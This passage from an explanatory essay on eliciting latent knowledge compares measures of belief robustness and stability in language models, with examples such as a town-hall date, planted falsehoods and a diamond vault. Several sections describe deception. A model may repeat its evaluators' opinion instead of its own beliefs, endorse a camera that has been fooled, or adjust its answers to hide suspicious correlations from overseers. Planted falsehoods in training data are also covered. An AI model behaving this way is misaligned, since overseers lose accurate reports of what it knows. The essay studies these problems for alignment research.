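The stability calculation doesn't use the model's answers or whether they are correct, but it helps to predict which correct answers will stay correct when the question is changed. Shi and colleagues took questions that a Qwen model with 7 billion weights had answered correctly in their original form, then changed them in a way that they had left out of the calculation. The model answered 83.8 percent of the changed questions correctly where stability was high and 66.3 percent where it was low. Stability did not always increase with accuracy, since a Qwen model with 32 billion weights was more accurate than one with 14 billion but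 had less stable states.

A brittle truth should usually score low on this measure and a robust truth high. A planted falsehood could score as high as a robust truth, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. In fact, Shi and colleagues used stability to improve methods for editing facts into a model. For one method, this raised the share of edits that worked in Llama 2 from 76 to 91 percent, and success with other wordings from 54 to 69 percent.

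The stuck answer is harder to classify. Suppose that rewording a multiplication question moves the network's state by 2 units, while the typical distance between two different multiplication questions is 8. The stability is 1 / (1 + 2/8) = 0.8. If the network hardly distinguished one multiplication question from another, the typical distance might be 1, and the stability would fall to 1 / (1 + 2/1), or about 0.33. The measure can therefore detect a general failure to tell questions apart, but it would miss a network that confused only 7 × 8 with 7 × 9, because one pair has little effect on the typical distance. It would also miss a network whose states for the two questions differed but led to the same output.

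*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) instead measures how well a belief fits with the other claims a model accepts or leaves open. The score is the share of those claims that the model can take as given, one at a time, while the belief's probability stays above a threshold. Suppose a network leaves open ten other claims about the town, one of which is that the hall burned down in 1847. If only that claim pushes the probability of "1874" below the threshold, the score is 0.9.

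Dies and colleagues compared beliefs that a model held with similar probability but that differed in this score, then had a user repeatedly disagree with the model. The model's confidence moved more for the lower-scoring beliefs in 30 of 36 comparisons, though the difference was clearly above zero in only 11. The researchers point out that a wrong judgment that resisted all counterevidence would be very stable but unreliable, so they treat stability as a description of a model's beliefs and advise against optimizing for it.

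### Agents that adapt to every change

All these measures score an answer or state higher when it stays the same. Friedl and colleagues use a kind of robustness that often requires an answer to change. They describe the world as a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and separate nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. An agent is robustly capable if, for every shift in how those variables behave, it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under that shift.

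Their example is an agent that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. The station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on. When a robustly capable agent learns of this, it stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements and from how windy the place usually is.

They define ELK as the problem of specifying a training strategy that produces an agent that can answer questions about its environment, is robustly capable and is honest. The answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every alternative value y′,

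Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the agent observes),

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. The answer is truthful if Y really is y. Two of the researchers, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, had already proved that in most environments an agent that adapts well enough to every shift must have learned the true causal structure. Friedl and colleagues add that if the agent's observations are also enough to settle the question, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

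This standard can conflict with belief depth. Suppose a user gives the network good evidence that the town register is a forgery. A robustly capable agent would become less confident in "1874" and might give it up. But a network that defended the date against every objection would score well on resistance to challenge. Even a true answer that the network gives robustly therefore meets the standard only if the network would give it up for good reasons.

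### Why a robustly capable agent can be dishonest

Friedl and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem about training in which an evaluator rewards the answers it thinks are correct. If the evaluator is right throughout training, an honest agent earns the same reward as one that repeats the evaluator's opinion, as with the two models that Christiano and colleagues compare. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training may therefore produce either one, even if the evaluator would be wrong in some other situation. The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, because every robustly capable agent will then copy those mistakes.

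The theorem does not establish how likely the dishonest agent is. It also does not rule out strategies that favor one agent over the other based on something besides behavior, such as an agent's internal activity.

An agent that repeats the evaluator's opinion can pass most tests of robust answers. Suppose the system guarding the diamond has fooled the camera. The agent would say the diamond was in place however its overseers worded the question, because they base their opinion on the camera's picture. It could use the same claim in related tasks and defend it in a debate. Its own model of the world could be excellent, but it would not be reporting what that model contained.

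### Knowledge as commitment

*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) proposes that as a system gains knowledge, its performance depends more on the state of the world. Flint's example is a computer that scans the sky for a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. At first the computer has a fair chance of finding the satellite wherever it is. As observations come in, it settles on one position. Just before it transmits, the computer will do very well if the satellite is there and very badly if it is anywhere else.

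Flint suggests testing for latent knowledge by "kidnapping" a system into a different environment and comparing its performance with how it would have done there from the start. The larger the drop in performance, the more knowledge the system had of its old environment. For example, suppose a go-kart's computer uses a camera to plan each turn, and we could freeze the world as the kart entered a right turn and replace the turn with a left one. The kart would do worse than if it had approached the left turn normally, because it had already partly committed to going right. A cruder kart that drives straight until it hits a wall would do equally well either way.

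One system can meet both this standard and the standard for a robustly capable agent, though the two may seem to conflict. The weather agent learns that the gauge has jammed before it has to answer, while the go-kart gets no warning that the turn has changed.

For the town hall, the test moves a network from our world to one where the hall burned in 1875 and compares it with a network trained there. Suppose networks with the brittle date give their own world's date in 60 percent of wordings, and networks with the robust date do so in 95 percent. The moved network would then score about 60 percentage points lower than the one trained there if its date is brittle, and about 95 points lower if its date is robust. By this test, both kinds of network have some knowledge of the date, and the robust kind has more.

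The test gives a very different result for the planted falsehood. If cakes had baked best at 400 °F, the researchers could still have fabricated documents recommending 450 °F. A network trained in that world would make the same mistake as the one we moved there. The moved network does no worse than the one trained there, so by this test it has no knowledge of the right temperature. This is because the test compares whole histories, much as sensitivity does on the long reading of a method.

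In practice, however, researchers can change only the training documents. The test then can't distinguish a network that learned a planted falsehood from one that learned from the register, because both will follow their documents equally closely.

The proposal has another weakness, which shows up when a network always answers "56". If we move this network from a place where people ask for 7 × 8 to one where they ask for 7 × 9, it does much worse than a network trained in the new place to answer "63". Under the proposal, this loss counts as a sign of knowledge, but it shows only that the network had adapted to the question people used to ask, not that it can multiply.

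Flint rejects the proposal as a full definition because of another case, in which a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline but the ship sinks before anyone uses it. The map never affected anyone's performance, yet it seems wrong to deny that it contained knowledge. The proposal had seemed to work well for a go-kart that records masses of sensor data and never uses them, since it implies that this kart knows very little. A reader of Flint's post replied that the map and the recordings deserve the same treatment, because both contain information that is not available to whoever is steering.

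### The four answers compared

Nobody has applied all four proposals to the same set of answers, so the table gives what each one implies.

| Answer | Belief depth | Stable internal states | Robust capability | Flint's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle truth | Shallow | Probably unstable | Fails | Some knowledge |
| Robust truth | Deep, if the network also uses the date in other tasks | Stable | Passes only if the network would give up the date for good reasons | More knowledge |
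| Planted falsehood | Deep, unless the claim is blatantly false | Probably stable | Fails if the network has enough evidence of the truth | No knowledge, if the planting did not depend on the truth |
| Stuck answer | Shallow, if challenges expose contradictions | Depends on whether the network confuses many questions | Fails | Some knowledge, though not of multiplication |

Robust capability gives the most sensible results overall, but it is a property of a whole agent under every possible shift. No existing network has it, and no finite set of tests could establish it. Researchers can use only belief depth and internal stability, and a plausible planted falsehood is likely to score higher than a brittle truth on both measures.

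### True information that robustness misses

Shi and colleagues found evidence that a model can hold the right answer to a question even when a changed version of the question leads it to give a wrong one. They ran a model on the changed version and replaced its internal state with the one from the original. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when the state came from a different question of the same kind.

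The false law of gravity is a more troubling example, because the model relied on the planted law in physics problems but could also recognize it as false. An overseer who tested the model only with physics problems would have found that it consistently treated the law as true, and concluded that it did not know the truth.

This matters for ELK because overseers want to learn any true information a model holds, especially if it contradicts the model's usual answer. Suppose they say a model knows something only if it gives the same answer to 95 percent of the wordings of a question. A trace of information that the diamond is gone might affect only a few answers. The model would then not know about the theft by their definition, and they could count it as honest when it said the diamond was safe.

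The case for saying that the predictor in the vault knows about the tampering always depended on the predicted picture, not on robust answers. The information about the tampering affects that picture even if it never affects an answer to a question, whereas the sunken map affected nothing.

### Belief or knowledge as the target

A defender of robustness can reply that ELK requires only an honest report of what the model believes. Friedl and colleagues define honesty only in terms of the agent's own model of the world, and they note that truthfulness may be too much to ask of an agent that lacks the relevant information. They compare such an agent to a football referee who relies on assistants who are right 99 percent of the time. If the assistants wrongly report a player offside and the referee repeats their call, the referee is honest but mistaken. Similarly, if a network reports a planted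 baking temperature and the report matches its belief, ELK has not failed.

Overseers also could not add a test for truth, because they would not need to ask the model if they could check for themselves whether the diamond was in the vault.

The reply is right about what a solution to ELK has to achieve, and it shows that planted falsehoods do not count against robustness as a sign of belief. But it does not help with the model that both used and rejected the false law of gravity, because we cannot tell from robustness whether it believed the law. An honest report may also be of little use to the overseers. If someone plants thousands of documents claiming that a certain camera cannot be fooled, the model could honestly report that the picture is genuine, and the overseers would still lose the diamond.

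Simply asking a capable model can work well if the goal is to measure what it believes. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, one stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of the belief they had inferred from all of a model's responses. But they were predicting the model's other answers and choices, so a model that always gave its evaluators' opinion could also be very predictable.

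Overseers can also look for suspicious patterns across many answers without knowing which answers are true. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a vault system guarding a diamond has a 1 percent chance of stopping a thief. Actions that people can see but do not understand give it a 49 percent chance of fooling the camera, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People think fooling the camera is as unlikely as stopping the thief, so whenever the diamond looks safe, they consider the two explanations equally likely.

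A model that repeated human opinion would put the chances of tampering and of a successful defense at about 25 percent each, but the chance of both at only 0.5 percent, because either one is enough to explain the picture. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 percent. An honest model would give 49 percent for tampering, 1 percent for a successful defense and 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5 percent, for both, as independence predicts. The overseers could therefore penalize the first model's negative correlation without finding out what happened to the diamond.

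Christiano and colleagues describe how a dishonest model could pass this test. It could start from human opinion, work out which correlations would look suspicious and adjust its answers to remove them. Coherent answers are better evidence of honesty if nobody has trained the model to produce them.

### Checking where an answer came from

Robustness doesn't distinguish a date learned from a careful register from a temperature learned from fabricated documents, so we could add a test of origin. An answer would count as knowledge only if it was robust and came from a record that someone made because of the fact. The date from the town register would pass, but the temperature from the fabricated baking guides would not. The test would also exclude the 20 true claims that Slocum and colleagues planted, if the team would have planted those claims regardless of their truth.

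Someone would then have to find the source of each answer. Methods for tracing answers to training documents often miss the right ones, especially when many documents contain the same fact, as they do after large-scale planting. Even if the search succeeded, the documents might look like ordinary textbooks and news reports. A person would have to check who wrote them and why, and the model would be little help, since the sources' credibility hardly affected what it learned.

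Some answers have never been recorded. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Johann Galle first saw it through a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from its calculated position. Under a test that required a record of the planet, nobody would have counted as knowing of it before then. The tampering in the vault is similar, because nobody wrote it down and the predictor has to work it out. ELK matters most for answers like these, which a test requiring a record would exclude.

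We could test how an inferred answer depends on the evidence. If we gave a model data in which Uranus had a regular orbit, it should no longer infer another planet from that orbit. In the vault example, overseers could give the predictor actions that leave the camera alone and check whether the internal signal they associate with tampering disappears. This would be a good test for tricks crude enough for the overseers to recognize, but if a trick were too subtle, they would not know which actions left the camera alone and would have to trust that the signal still indicated tampering.
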